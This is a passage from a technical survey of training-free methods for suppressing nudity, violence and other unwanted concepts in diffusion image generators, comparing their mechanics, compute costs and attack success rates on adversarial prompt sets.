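During generation, the method adds up the contributions from earlier steps and a look-ahead for the current one. Each noise prediction implies an estimate of the finished image, obtained by removing all the predicted noise at once. The method treats the estimates for the prompt, the concept and the empty prompt as the centres of normal distributions with the same spread. The divergences between these distributions then reduce to the same squared differences as before, multiplied by k/2, where k is a setting.

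The look-ahead therefore requires no additional network run. It also adds no information to the current predictions, and k mainly sets the weight of the current step relative to earlier ones. Reducing k from 16 to 2, with the threshold scaled to match, raised the attack success rate on MMA-Diffusion from 16% to 39%.

If presence is at or below the threshold, the sampler leaves the prediction for the prompt alone. If it is above, the sampler makes the smallest change to that prediction that brings presence down to the threshold. Write Δ for ε(n) − ε(∅), the usual negative direction. Subtracting ηΔ from the prediction lowers presence by exactly kη‖Δ‖², so the required weight is

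η = (presence − threshold) / (k‖Δ‖²)

Suppose presence is 0.5, the threshold is 0.1, k is 1 and ‖Δ‖² is 0.8. The weight is then 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and subtracting half of Δ lowers presence by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, to 0.1. A presence of 0.05 is below the threshold, so there is no correction. Unlike odds, the weight grows linearly with the excess over the threshold, so an error in the estimated presence causes only a proportional error in the weight.

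In practice, the method makes more than the smallest change. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the researchers set k to 16 and the threshold to 30, then multiply the weight by 1.8. In the small example, that multiplier would raise the weight to 0.9 and push presence down to −0.22, well past the threshold. Lowering the multiplier to 1.4 raised the attack success rate on MMA-Diffusion from 16% to 42%. The geometric argument therefore explains the direction of the correction and when it starts, but the correction's strength comes from tuning. Stable Diffusion 3 needed a k of 1,024 and a threshold of 0.

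The weight also behaves oddly when the text for the concept barely changes the network's prediction. Δ is then short, and because ‖Δ‖² is in the denominator, the weight becomes large. If the excess over the threshold stays the same, halving the length of Δ doubles the length of the whole correction ηΔ. A vague or poorly understood safety concept could therefore cause larger changes than a clear one, provided that presence passes the threshold.

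The researchers checked whether presence tracks real content by comparing it with NudeNet's nudity probability for images generated from two collections of adversarial prompts and from ordinary captions. They report a strong positive correlation. However, they used the score from a complete 50-step run, while the safeguard has to act on partial scores, often in the early steps that largely determine the composition.

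They also used presence to choose the text of the safety concept. They scored terms from the word lists of two earlier methods on images from adversarial prompts and kept seven with high scores, including "Nudity", "Erotic Art" and "Sexual Acts". This selection method is useful to operators because the same terms also improved suppression for the two earlier methods. But the images came from P4D and MMA-Diffusion, two of the collections later used to test the safeguard, which probably inflated the results there. On MMA-Diffusion, the attack success rate was 16% with the selected terms and 27% with eight terms suggested by the language model Grok.

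To suppress several concepts, the method applies one correction after another, each with its own presence score, so generation time grows with the number of concepts. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image took 3.2 seconds without a safeguard, 4.8 seconds when suppressing nudity, and 6.4 seconds when suppressing both nudity and violence.

### Guidance in part of the picture

Dynamic negative guidance and concept removal guidance each set a single weight for the whole latent, so if one figure in a crowded street is nude, both methods also push the buildings and sky away from nudity. *Detect and Guide* (2025) uses cross-attention to limit the correction to the region where the concept appears.

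Ordinary attention maps outline objects poorly, and the map for a word like "nudity" may be even worse, since nudity is a property of a body and has no outline of its own. The method therefore replaces existing words with optimised tokens, whose embeddings are adjusted until their attention maps mark the unwanted concept in a noisy latent. During generation, the map for such a token shows whether and where the concept is present, and the sampler adapts the strength of the safety guidance accordingly. Unlike the mask M in semantic guidance, this map should be empty when the concept is absent, which leaves the image unchanged.

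The guidance cannot correct a concept that the detector misses. Li and colleagues tested the detector on its own, with the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless prompts. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it flagged between 37% and 87% of the prompts in six collections of nudity prompts, and 39% and 23% in two collections of violence prompts.

These figures may understate the detector's value as part of a safeguard. Li and colleagues count every prompt in an unsafe collection as unsafe, even if the resulting image is harmless, but a detector that looks for nudity in the image should not flag such cases. The detector also did well on harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, raising false alarms for about 8% of them on both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3.5 Medium. Only one or two of the seven detectors in the comparison had rates that low.

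TraSCE, a 2024 method by Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues, adds a localised loss gradient to a negative prompt. A loss here is a number that measures how strongly generation is heading towards the unwanted concept. Its gradient gives the change to the latent that would reduce this number fastest, and the sampler moves the latent in that direction. Such a correction is more flexible than subtracting Δ, because it can follow any direction that lowers the loss. Computing the gradient means tracing the calculation backwards through the network, which takes far longer than another prediction. *Concept Removal Guidance* gives these times on one type of GPU:

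| Seconds per image | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 3.20 | 6.01 | 5.52 |
| Negative prompt | 3.20 | 6.01 | 5.52 |
| Dynamic negative guidance | 4.82 | 8.69 | 7.46 |
| Concept removal guidance | 4.80 | 8.68 | 7.47 |
| TraSCE | 11.59 | 25.12 | 23.23 |

TraSCE roughly quadruples the time per image, while making one extra prediction adds between a third and a half. Images take as long with the negative prompt as with no safeguard, so the researchers probably tested the ordinary negative prompt rather than the separate term in their formula.

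### Decoupled safety control

All these methods use the text or token for the unwanted concept to specify what to avoid, help detect it, set the direction of the correction, and determine when the correction stops. *Decoupled Safety Control*, published in October 2026, argues that using the same text or token for all of these fails when harmful and harmless content overlap. For example, much of what a prompt for an underwear advertisement legitimately asks for is close to nudity, so a correction strong enough to prevent nudity can also ruin the advertisement.

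Decoupled safety control adds a decision procedure to an existing safeguard. With safe latent diffusion, it uses the three predictions that the safeguard already computes. The difference ε(c) − ε(n) serves as evidence of what to suppress, and ε(c) − ε(∅) as evidence of what to keep. At each step, the procedure then considers three options:

- Suppress: apply a direct correction against the unwanted concept.
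- Balance: apply a correction that takes account of the harmless parts of the prompt.
- Release: fall back on what the underlying safeguard would have done anyway.

The first two options each come with a candidate correction, and the procedure rates the candidates with four numbers. Unsafe pressure measures how well the correction lines up with the evidence of what to suppress. Preservation demand measures how compatible the option is with what to keep. Both are calculated as (1 + cos)/2, where cos is the cosine of the angle between two directions, so they run from 0 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. Entanglement measures the overlap between the direction that suppresses and the direction that preserves, using the cosine itself with negative values set to 0. Scope is the average share of the picture or prompt that the correction covers, if the safeguard supplies a map of that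 coverage, and 1 otherwise.

An option qualifies if preservation demand and scope are high enough and entanglement is low enough. The procedure picks the qualifying option with the highest unsafe pressure, or releases if neither qualifies.

Suppose the limit on entanglement is 0.3 and both options pass the other two tests. The direct correction has an unsafe pressure of 0.9 and an entanglement of 0.6, while the balanced one has 0.75 and 0.1. The direct correction is disqualified, so the procedure chooses the balanced one, even though it opposes the concept less squarely. If the balanced correction had an entanglement of 0.4, the procedure would release. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

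The sampler finally scales the chosen correction u and adds it to the safeguard's own step in the form

(1 − ρ) · α · u

where α sets the strength and ρ the degree of release. At ρ = 1 the addition vanishes. Release therefore doesn't leave the image unprotected, since safe latent diffusion or SAFREE continues underneath. It does mean that the procedure steps back exactly when harmful and harmless content are hardest to separate, and the result then depends on a safeguard that the procedure was supposed to improve.

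The researchers recorded these decisions for SAFREE on MMA-Diffusion prompts. The average size of the correction rose from 1.13 in the quarter of cases with the lowest unsafe pressure to 2.01 in the quarter with the highest. It fell from 1.95 to 1.15 as preservation demand increased. These figures confirm that the procedure behaves as designed, but they come from adversarial prompts, so they don't show how often it intervenes in harmless images.

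It is also hard to tell how much each part of the procedure contributes. The full procedure lowered SAFREE's attack success rate on these prompts by 43.4 percentage points, and each of the five replacements mentioned earlier made that reduction 22.7 to 32.5 points smaller. These five losses add up to more than three times the full reduction, so the stages evidently depend on one another, and a simpler procedure might achieve much of the same effect.

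The combination adds little time. On an H100 GPU, it took 5.10 seconds per image, compared with 4.94 for SAFREE alone. The number of settings is probably a greater burden for operators, who have to choose three thresholds and the rules for strength and release.

### Stopping generation instead of steering it

A safeguard that estimates whether a concept is present can also use the estimate to stop generation. Conditional Semantic Trajectory Interception (CSTI), the October 2026 method by Li and colleagues introduced earlier, does this. It leaves every image it accepts unchanged and returns nothing for the rest.

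CSTI reads the differences in activation at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50 from one layer near the middle of the network. Each channel of the layer has a value at every position in the picture, and CSTI summarises these values by their mean and their root mean square, which measures overall size regardless of sign. Across all generators and collections, the method caught 94.5% of unsafe prompts with both measures, 85.9% with the mean alone and 82.6% with the root mean square alone.

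Principal component analysis compresses the summaries from the three steps to 128 numbers, and a linear classifier turns these into a risk score. Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each generator and each type of content, using 144 examples of the unwanted concept and 256 harmless ones. They included no adversarial prompts, so the attacks in the test were new to the classifiers.

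To choose a threshold, the method ranks each new score against the scores of 200 other harmless prompts. It stops generation if

(1 + number of harmless prompts with an equal or higher score) / 201 ≤ 0.075

which means that at most 14 of the 200 may score as high. If users' harmless requests resemble these 200 prompts, this rule keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 7.5% on average.

For the main comparison, Li and colleagues instead set the threshold so that each detector flagged 5% of 300 harmless test prompts. The averages below give nudity and violence equal weight.

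| Generator | Unsafe prompts caught, average | Weakest collection | Time saved by stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 94.9% | 83.1% (I2P, violence) | 71% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 94.8% | 84.7% (I2P, violence) | 70% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 94.8% | 84.3% (I2P, violence) | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 92.4% | 78.4% (MMA-Diffusion, nudity) | 61% |
| Z-Image | 95.8% | 91.7% (I2P, violence) | 62% |

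CSTI had the highest detection rate in 37 of 40 combinations of generator and collection. The next best detector on each generator was 4 to 16 percentage points behind on average. The results are impressive for a linear classifier, but in practice an operator can't tune the threshold on the same harmless prompts later used to measure false alarms, so performance may differ somewhat.

With steps 5, 10 and 15 combined, the method produced false alarms on 4.2% of harmless test prompts, well below the intended limit of 7.5%. Versions that used only one of these steps exceeded the limit, with rates of 15.9%, 13.5% and 10.4% respectively. This suggests that the 200 prompts used to set the threshold didn't fully represent the test prompts. An operator whose users write unusual prompts could also get more false alarms than intended with the full method.

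Harmless prompts that come close to an unsafe concept are a harder test. Li and colleagues retrained CSTI with 200 such prompts from OVERT, a collection designed to reveal excessive refusals, and tested it on 1,600 others. It wrongly stopped 5.3% of these on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

False alarms matter more here than in a method that steers generation, because a flagged request produces no image. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 requests are unsafe. A detector that catches 94% of them and has a 5% false-alarm rate would stop 94 unsafe requests and 495 harmless ones, so about five out of six refusals would be mistakes.

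An operator could soften these mistakes by applying negative guidance to the flagged requests and letting generation continue. The guidance would have little time to work, however, because CSTI makes its decision 30% of the way through generation, and in Ban and colleagues' experiments, a negative prompt that began after 37% no longer removed objects. Deciding at step 5 would leave more time. Using that step alone, CSTI caught 88% of unsafe prompts for nudity and 85% for violence at a 5% false-alarm rate.

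## Methods that act on the prompt's embedding or use example images

Most of the methods described so far subtract the network's prediction for a text that names the unwanted concept. They work poorly when that prediction doesn't match what the user's prompt would produce. Some methods instead change the embedding of the user's prompt before it reaches the network. Others, such as Safety-Guided Flow, define the unwanted content with example images rather than words.

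### SAFREE

Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, start from a list of unsafe terms, such as "Sexual Acts" and "Pornography" for nudity. The embeddings of these terms form the columns of a matrix C, and the weighted sums of the columns make up the unsafe subspace. The matrix

P = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ

projects any vector onto this subspace. With I for the identity matrix, (I − P)v is the part of a vector v outside the subspace, and its length is the distance from v to the unsafe terms.

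To find the tokens that carry the unsafe meaning, SAFREE leaves out each token in turn, averages the embeddings of the rest, and measures the distance from this average to the subspace of unsafe terms. A larger distance suggests that the omitted token was pulling the average towards those terms. SAFREE flags a token when the distance measured without it is more than 1% above the mean distance for the other tokens.

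Suppose embeddings have only two numbers and the unsafe subspace is the horizontal axis. A prompt has two harmless tokens at (0.1, 1.0) and an unsafe one at (0.9, 0.2). Without the unsafe token, the average is (0.1, 1.0), at a distance of 1.0 from the axis. Without either harmless token it is (0.5, 0.6), at a distance of 0.6. SAFREE therefore flags the unsafe token and removes the part of it that lies along the axis, leaving (0, 0.2). In full, the new embedding of a flagged token p is

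Q(I − P)p

where Q projects the result onto the space spanned by the averages, to keep it close to the original prompt. The other tokens stay as they are.

This test compares a prompt's tokens only with one another, so if the unsafe meaning is spread evenly over them, no token stands out and SAFREE changes nothing. A token in a harmless prompt, however, can easily exceed a margin of 1%. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that prompts with a more implicit unsafe meaning can still get past the method.

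SAFREE then sets the number of steps that use the altered embedding:

10 · sigmoid(1 − cos(p, p′))

Here p′ is the prompt's embedding after projecting every token, cos is the cosine similarity, and sigmoid(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). The more the projection changes the prompt, the more steps use the altered embedding. The number varies little, though, from 5 steps at a cosine of 1 to 7 at 0 and 9 at −1. In a run of 50 steps, the network receives the altered embedding for only 10 to 18% of the steps, presumably the first ones, and the original prompt for the rest. The method therefore relies heavily on the early steps to fix the composition.

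The last component adjusts features inside the network. A Fourier transform separates coarse patterns from fine ones, and SAFREE multiplies a coarse component by a factor below 1 wherever the altered prompt makes it larger than the original prompt does. This is meant to prevent over-smoothed textures. (One sentence in the paper reverses the condition, but the formula and the rest of the explanation agree.)

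SAFREE requires no training. It took 9.85 seconds to generate an image with 100 sampling steps on one type of GPU. Models with edited weights, which sample in the ordinary way, took about 6.8 seconds. The main test measured how often attacks succeeded in producing nudity with Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Prompts | No safeguard | SAFREE |
|---|---|---|
| I2P | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| P4D | 98.7% | 38.4% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 83.1% | 11.4% |
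| MMA-Diffusion | 95.7% | 58.5% |
| UnlearnDiff | 69.7% | 28.2% |

The CLIP score on ordinary COCO captions fell only from 31.3 to 31.1. Finding the right tokens seems to matter more than the projection. When Yoon and colleagues replaced the flagged tokens with an empty embedding instead, the rate was lower than the full method's on MMA-Diffusion (51.2%) but higher on P4D (43.0%). The projection slightly improved image quality.

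SAFREE can also affect concepts close to the target. When SAFREE was set to remove "Van Gogh", GPT-4o recognised his style in 35% of images whose prompts named him, down from 95%. For other artists, recognition of their styles fell from 95% to 85%.

### Safe Text Embedding Guidance

SAFREE computes the new embedding from the prompt alone. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Na, Kang and colleagues, 2025) also uses the image as it is being generated. The method requires a safety function g that gives safer finished images higher scores. For nudity, g is minus the sum of NudeNet's confidence scores for the exposed regions it detects. For violence, g is minus the CLIP score between the image and a text about violence.

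At each active step, the sampler does the following:

1. Predict the noise from the noisy image z and the prompt's embedding c, which gives an estimate x̂(z, c) of the finished image.
2. Compute the gradient of g with respect to the embedding.
3. Replace c with c + ρ∇g(x̂(z, c)), where ρ sets the strength.
4. Predict the noise again with the new embedding and take the denoising step.

Suppose NudeNet detects an exposed region with a confidence of 0.700, and raising one number in the embedding by 0.01 would lower the confidence to 0.699. The gradient for that number has magnitude 0.1, so with ρ = 2 the update raises the number by 0.2.

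Moving the latent itself along the gradient of log g would be more direct. Na and colleagues show that this samples correctly, apart from approximation errors, if g is proportional to the true probability that an image is safe. A detector's confidence score may not be proportional to that probability, even if it ranks images correctly. In a two-dimensional test, they used two safety functions that ranked all points identically but fell off at different rates. Moving the latent worked well with the accurate function but gave a biased distribution with the other. Moving the embedding was less sensitive to the difference.

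Their explanation is that, for small ρ, changing the embedding adds this term to the score:

ρ∇_z(∇_c g · ∇_c log p(z|c))

Each gradient is taken with respect to the variable in its subscript. The product in the brackets is large when the change to the embedding that makes the image safer also makes the current noisy image more probable. The term therefore favours safe images that the model could plausibly produce. This is a reason to expect better images, but it doesn't guarantee safe ones.

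As with TraSCE, computing the gradient makes the method expensive. Na and colleagues measured time and memory for batches of four images.

| Safeguard | Seconds per batch | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 8.2 GB |
| SAFREE | 23.2 | 13.6 GB |
| Embedding guidance, fastest setting | 23.9 | 45.4 GB |
| Embedding guidance, slowest setting | 50.8 | 45.4 GB |
| Fastest setting, half precision | 14.0 | 22.8 GB |
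| Slowest setting, half precision | 35.0 | 22.8 GB |

Half precision, which stores numbers with fewer bits, would also speed up a model with no safeguard, so the 14.0 seconds don't mean that the guidance adds no time. Operators can save time by applying the updates at only some of the steps, or only at steps where the estimated image scores as unsafe.

Na and colleagues tested nudity suppression in Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 95 prompts from Ring-A-Bell, using 50 steps and a guidance scale of 7.5. The share of images in which NudeNet found no nudity rose from 8% to 79% at the method's fastest setting and 92% at its slowest. But NudeNet also supplied the gradient for the guidance, so an image could pass because the guidance exploited the detector's errors. To address this, the researchers also report results from a second nudity classifier.

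The violence test is more independent because CLIP guided the images and a different model, GPT-4o, judged them. On 250 Ring-A-Bell prompts, the strictest threshold raised the share of safe images from 4% to 77% on Stable Diffusion XL, from 12% to 68% on Stable Diffusion 3, and from 11% to 70% on FLUX. Stricter thresholds also changed the images more. On FLUX, perceptual similarity to the original images (1 means identical) was 0.85 at the mildest threshold and 0.60 at the strictest. On harmless COCO captions, nudity guidance for Stable Diffusion 1.4 improved FID from 23.2 to 22.0 but lowered the CLIP score from 31.96 to 31.14.

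### Safe Denoiser

*Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of unsafe images to specify the unwanted content. Its derivation starts from x̂, the estimate of the finished image. For a perfectly trained model, x̂ is the average of all clean images that could have led to the noisy image z, weighted by their probability.

Divide all images into safe and unsafe ones, and let q be the probability that z came from an unsafe one. The overall average is then a mixture:

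x̂ = (1 − q) · x̂(safe) + q · x̂(unsafe)

Solving for the safe part gives

x̂(safe) = x̂ + [q/(1 − q)] · (x̂ − x̂(unsafe))

The weight is the odds that the image is unsafe. This is equivalent to exact negation, but uses estimates of the finished image instead of noise predictions.

For a small example, let an image be a single number. Safe images have the values 0 and 2, each with a probability of 40%, and unsafe images have the value 4, with a probability of 20%. The noise has a standard deviation of 1. At z = 3, the probability of an unsafe image is 33% and the ordinary estimate is 2.63. The odds are 0.49, so the safe estimate is

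2.63 + 0.49 × (2.63 − 4) = 1.96

At z = 1, where the probability of an unsafe image is 0.5%, averaging only the safe images changes the estimate slightly, from 1.01 to 1.00.

Nobody can average over every safe and unsafe image, so the practical method approximates x̂(unsafe) and the odds using stored unsafe images. For each stored image, it uses the similarity formula from Safety-Guided Flow to compute a number K, which falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between the image and z grows. It approximates x̂(unsafe) as the average of the stored images weighted by K, and the odds as the average value of K times a constant η.

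This second, crude approximation keeps the numerator of the odds but drops the denominator, which measures how likely z is to have come from a safe image. In the example, the exact odds rise from 3.7 at z = 4 to about 200 at z = 6, a point beyond the unsafe image that hardly any safe image could have produced. Between the same points, K with a width of 1 falls from 1 to 0.14. As printed, the formula also limits the weight to η, which was 0.33 with SAFREE and 0.03 with safe latent diffusion, whereas the exact odds have no upper limit.

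The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't extend to the practical method. In the researchers' two-dimensional test, samples generated with the exact weight avoided the unsafe region and covered the safe one. At half that weight, samples entered the unsafe region. At twice that weight, they avoided both the unsafe region and safe areas near it.

For text prompts, Kim and colleagues apply the correction only in the first 22% of the process and switch it off when K is below a threshold. They found that late corrections damage details, because an average of unsafe images acts like structured noise. Adding the correction to SAFREE with 515 unsafe images raised the time per image from 4.22 to 4.24 seconds, and using 3,000 images raised it to 4.29.

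The main nudity test had the same setup as the test of Safety-Guided Flow described earlier, with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 515 unsafe images.

| Attack success rate | Ring-A-Bell (79 prompts) | UnlearnDiff (116 prompts) | MMA-Diffusion (1,000 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe latent diffusion + Safe Denoiser | 35.4% | 52.6% | 48.1% |
| SAFREE + Safe Denoiser | 12.7% | 20.7% | 46.9% |

On MMA-Diffusion, the rates were 88.1% for safe latent diffusion alone, 60.1% for SAFREE alone, and 63.3% for Safe Denoiser alone. Kim and colleagues attribute the large gain over safe latent diffusion to the prompts, which don't explicitly mention nudity and so contain little that text-based methods can act on.

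Safe Denoiser lowered Stable Diffusion 3's rate on Ring-A-Bell from 30.4% to 20.3%. Yoon and colleagues had measured a Ring-A-Bell rate of 64.6% for the same model without a safeguard, so rates from the two papers aren't directly comparable.

### Shielded Diffusion

Kirchhof, Thornton and colleagues (2024), in *Shielded Diffusion*, also push generation away from stored images, but they use a fixed boundary instead of a probability. Each stored image y has a shield, a ball of radius r around it. If the estimate x̂ falls inside, the sampler adds

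(r/‖x̂ − y‖ − 1) · (x̂ − y)

With a radius of 5 and a distance of 2, the factor is 1.5 and the push has a length of 3, which moves the estimate exactly to the edge. At a distance of 5 or more, there is no push. Safe Denoiser's weight instead fades gradually with distance, with no cutoff unless the optional threshold is used.

If the shields don't overlap, the corrected estimate always lies outside them, and Kirchhof and colleagues show that the finished image does too. If shields overlap, their pushes can cancel each other. The guarantee covers only distance from the stored images, so an unsafe image just outside every shield still satisfies it.

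The researchers designed the method to make images more varied and to avoid near-copies of existing pictures. In their largest test, they shielded all 1.2 million ImageNet training images while generating 50,000 new ones with EDMv2, a model that takes class labels instead of text. Without shields, 7.6% of the generated images were within the radius of a training image. The most thorough search for nearby shields reduced this to 0.16% but raised the time per image from 2.43 to 13.54 seconds. A faster search took 4.63 seconds per image and reduced the share to 1.08%. Almost all of the added time came from the search rather than the push itself.

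Preventing near-copies is much easier than suppressing a concept. Kirchhof and colleagues found that distance in the latent space mostly reflects colour and composition. A nude in a new pose against a different background can therefore be far from every stored nude, while a harmless picture with similar colours can be close to one. The researchers suggest measuring distance in a space that better reflects meaning, but leave this to future work.

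Kim and colleagues tested removing a whole category with both image-based methods. They used the Chihuahua pictures from ImageNet's validation set as the unwanted images and generated 50 images for each of the 1,000 classes. When Chihuahuas were requested, the share of images that a classifier recognised as Chihuahuas fell from 68% to zero with both methods. But both also ruined most of the harmless output. For the other 999 classes, the share of images recognised as the requested class fell from 76% to 14% with Safe Denoiser and to 1% with the method from *Shielded Diffusion*. These figures appear only in the appendix. Better settings might have done less damage. The *Shielded Diffusion* method, which was designed to prevent near-copies, used a radius of 300, and Safe Denoiser ran during the middle 60% of the process instead of at the start.

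### Content outside the list, classifier or example set

The operator must supply a term list for SAFREE, a classifier for embedding guidance, and a set of images for the other two methods. A term list is the easiest to create and change. Because SAFREE removes a whole subspace, it can also catch unlisted words whose embeddings are close to a combination of listed terms. It has no effect on nudity that appears when no token in the prompt is linked to those terms.

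Embedding guidance can respond to such nudity because the classifier runs on the estimated image. But if NudeNet detects no exposed region, the sum of its scores is zero and the guidance has no gradient. Suppressing a different concept requires a suitable classifier or, with CLIP, a new text description.

Example images can specify things that are hard to describe. Given the prompt "If Barbie were the face of the world's most famous paintings", Stable Diffusion 1.4 copied the style of Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, which the prompt doesn't mention. Safe Denoiser, given four versions of the painting as unwanted images, removed the style and kept Barbie. This is a single chosen example with a very narrow target.

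Broad categories are harder to cover with example images. Kim and colleagues used 1,000 female faces from a different but similar dataset to steer a face generator away from women, but the share of generated faces classified as female fell only from 64% to 56%. They found that a larger set of unsafe images gave better protection against nudity.

They also tested seven categories of inappropriate content at once, using 3,000 images generated from I2P prompts as the unwanted set and 10,000 prompts from another collection, CoPro. The average probability of inappropriate content, according to Q16, fell from 22.3% to 18.7% with Safe Denoiser alone and from 15.3% to 14.4% when they added it to SAFREE. However, adding it to SAFREE raised the probability for illegal activity from 14.4% to 16.1% and for shocking content from 15.0% to 15.9%. A mixed set may represent some categories poorly, and steering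 away from its average can avoid one kind of harm but not another.

Some example sets are also illegal to collect. Possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in most countries, so an ordinary operator can't use them to define what the generator should avoid.

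## Negative guidance in few-step and newer models

Most of the methods described so far assume that the sampler takes dozens of steps and runs the network at least twice per step. Many newer generators take fewer steps and run the network only once in each. They are made by distillation, which trains a model to produce in one to eight steps what an ordinary model produces in dozens. In these few-step models, a negative prompt tends to have no effect or to ruin the picture.

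### Why ordinary negative prompts fail

*VSF* reports that openly released few-step models, such as FLUX.1 schnell, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and SDXL-Lightning, usually run without classifier-free guidance. At each step the network makes only one prediction, for the user's prompt, so there is no second prediction to subtract (the case w = 1). The missing guidance and the small number of steps are separate problems, since FLUX.1 dev also lacks classifier-free guidance but takes about 25 steps.

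An operator can turn guidance on by adding the second run, but the results are poor. *Normalized Attention Guidance* (Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the size of the steps. Over many small steps, the model's estimates of the finished image for the two texts stay similar enough for their difference to describe the unwanted concept. After one large step, the estimates differ so much that subtracting one from the other produces severe artefacts.

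Few-step models also have little chance to correct an error, and one-step models have none. In a model with four evenly spaced steps, the first step covers 25% of the process, whereas attention to negative nouns peaked 13–17% of the way through in Ban and colleagues' experiments. The negative prompt therefore can't act on its target until much of the composition exists.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Supercharged One-step Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Negative Prompts*, using a small set of prompt pairs such as "A photo of a person" with the negative prompt "male". They generated 100 images per model and counted those without the unwanted feature. With four steps of FLUX.1 schnell, forced guidance raised the share of such images only from 23% to 30%. With one step, it lowered the share from 44% to zero, and in a one-step version of Stable Diffusion XL,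 from 25% to zero. The pictures for the two prompts had blended, so the negative prompt added the feature it named.

### Subtraction inside the attention layers

Nguyen and colleagues' remedy, Negative-Away Steer Attention (NASA), subtracts before the picture forms. Each cross-attention layer computes one output for the user's prompt, Z(c), and one for the negative text, Z(n), from the same image queries. It then passes on

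Z(c) − ηZ(n)

This adds 1.89% to the computation, whereas ordinary guidance doubles it. In the same test, the unwanted feature was absent from 97 to 100% of images on all three models. That count doesn't measure image quality, and Chen and colleagues found that NASA produced unnatural textures and broken images on FLUX.1 schnell even at low strength. Judging from the formula, one reason may be that NASA also subtracts whatever the two texts have in common, so if both give the same output Z, the layer passes on only (1 − η)Z.

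Nguyen and colleagues also used NASA during distillation to steer a one-step model away from undesirable images. This improved the model's score on a measure of human preference, which reflects general quality rather than suppression.

### Normalized Attention Guidance

Chen and colleagues' method limits how far the subtraction can move the attention output. It starts by extrapolating from the negative output past the prompt's output:

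E = Z(c) + η(Z(c) − Z(n))

This has the same form as the negative-prompt formula, with attention outputs in place of noise predictions. If the two texts give the same output, nothing changes. The method then measures the size of each token's vector by the sum of its absolute values, written ‖·‖₁, and shrinks E if it is more than τ times as large as Z(c):

Ê = min(1, τ‖Z(c)‖₁ / ‖E‖₁) · E

Finally, it mixes the result with the original output:

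αÊ + (1 − α)Z(c)

Suppose Z(c) = (3, 1), Z(n) = (1, 2.5) and η = 4. Extrapolation gives (11, −5), whose size is 16, four times that of Z(c). With τ = 2, the method halves this to (5.5, −2.5). With α = 0.25, the final output is (3.625, 0.125). The second number, which was larger in Z(n) than in Z(c), falls from 1 to 0.125, while the first rises only from 3 to 3.625. At these settings, the output can never exceed 1.25 times the size of Z(c), however large η is.

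On FLUX.1 schnell, quality deteriorated rapidly above a strength of η = 5 without the limits, while the full method preserved structure and colour in an example at η = 20. But FID and a human preference score were best at moderate strengths, between 4 and 8.

Chen and colleagues tested seven models that take 1 to 25 steps, using captions from COCO and the single negative prompt "Low resolution, blurry". On every model, the CLIP score rose by 0.4 to 0.7 points and FID improved, with a 2.9-point improvement on FLUX.1 dev. These gains are useful, but they reflect better pictures rather than the removal of a concept. The main evidence for removal is a set of examples with negative prompts such as "glasses" and "tiger". The researchers acknowledge that the method sometimes fails to suppress a concept fully.

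The added time per step depends heavily on the model:

| Model family | Ordinary guidance | Normalized Attention Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX | +100% | +87% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | +95% | +43% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | +34% | +22% |
| SANA | +90% | +13% |

The method repeats only the attention layers or, in models such as FLUX, the blocks that process text and image together. On FLUX it therefore takes nearly as much compute as the second run that distillation was meant to avoid.

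### Value Sign Flip

NASA and Normalized Attention Guidance use the same η everywhere in the picture. Value Sign Flip, the method introduced in *VSF*, lets the strength vary with the content. It places the tokens of both texts in one attention calculation and reverses the sign of the negative tokens' values:

softmax(Q[K(c), K(n)]ᵀ/√d) · [V(c), −ηV(n)]

The keys keep their sign. A location that resembles the unwanted concept therefore still attends to the negative tokens, but it receives the opposite of their content. If W is the share of a location's attention that goes to the user's prompt, the output is

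W·Z(c) − η(1 − W)·Z(n)

With η = 2, a location that gives 10% of its attention to the negative tokens receives 0.9Z(c) − 0.2Z(n). One that gives them 50% receives 0.5Z(c) − Z(n), which pushes it away from the negative prompt much more strongly. The weight adjusts at each location, layer and step without a separate detector.

The softmax divides a fixed amount of attention among all the tokens, so a longer negative text tends to take a larger share and leave less for the user's prompt. A safety concept with 20 terms might therefore need a lower η than a single word.

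In models where text and image tokens attend to each other, the reversed values would also distort the text. *VSF* solves this with two copies of the negative tokens. Only the image attends to the reversed copy, while the normal copy keeps the negative text up to date as the image develops. A simpler version, which reversed the text embedding before the layers computed keys and values, had almost no effect. This is probably because it also reversed the keys, which directs the suppression at the locations least like the unwanted concept.

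The paper's test collection, NegGenBench, is deliberately hard. It has 200 prompt pairs, and the negative prompt usually names an essential part of the requested object, such as the wheels of a bike. A vision-language model scored the images from 0 to 1.

| Method | Unwanted part absent | Follows the prompt | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negative guidance | 0.195 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Ordinary negative prompt, 28 steps | 0.300 | 1.000 | 0.956 |
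| Normalized Attention Guidance, retuned for removal | 0.320 | 0.975 | 0.901 |
| NASA | 0.380 | 0.970 | 0.867 |
| Value Sign Flip, quality setting | 0.420 | 0.980 | 0.986 |
| Value Sign Flip, strong setting | 0.545 | 0.870 | 0.952 |

The quality setting is the more convincing result because it more than doubles the removal score while barely degrading the rest of the image. The strong setting removes more but follows the prompt less often. Human raters also preferred the quality setting to the older attention methods for removal, although they judged only 10 selected prompts with two images each.

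### Orthogonal Negative Guidance

Ko and colleagues apply the idea behind Perp-Neg to attention outputs. They subtract only the part of the negative output that is perpendicular to the prompt's output:

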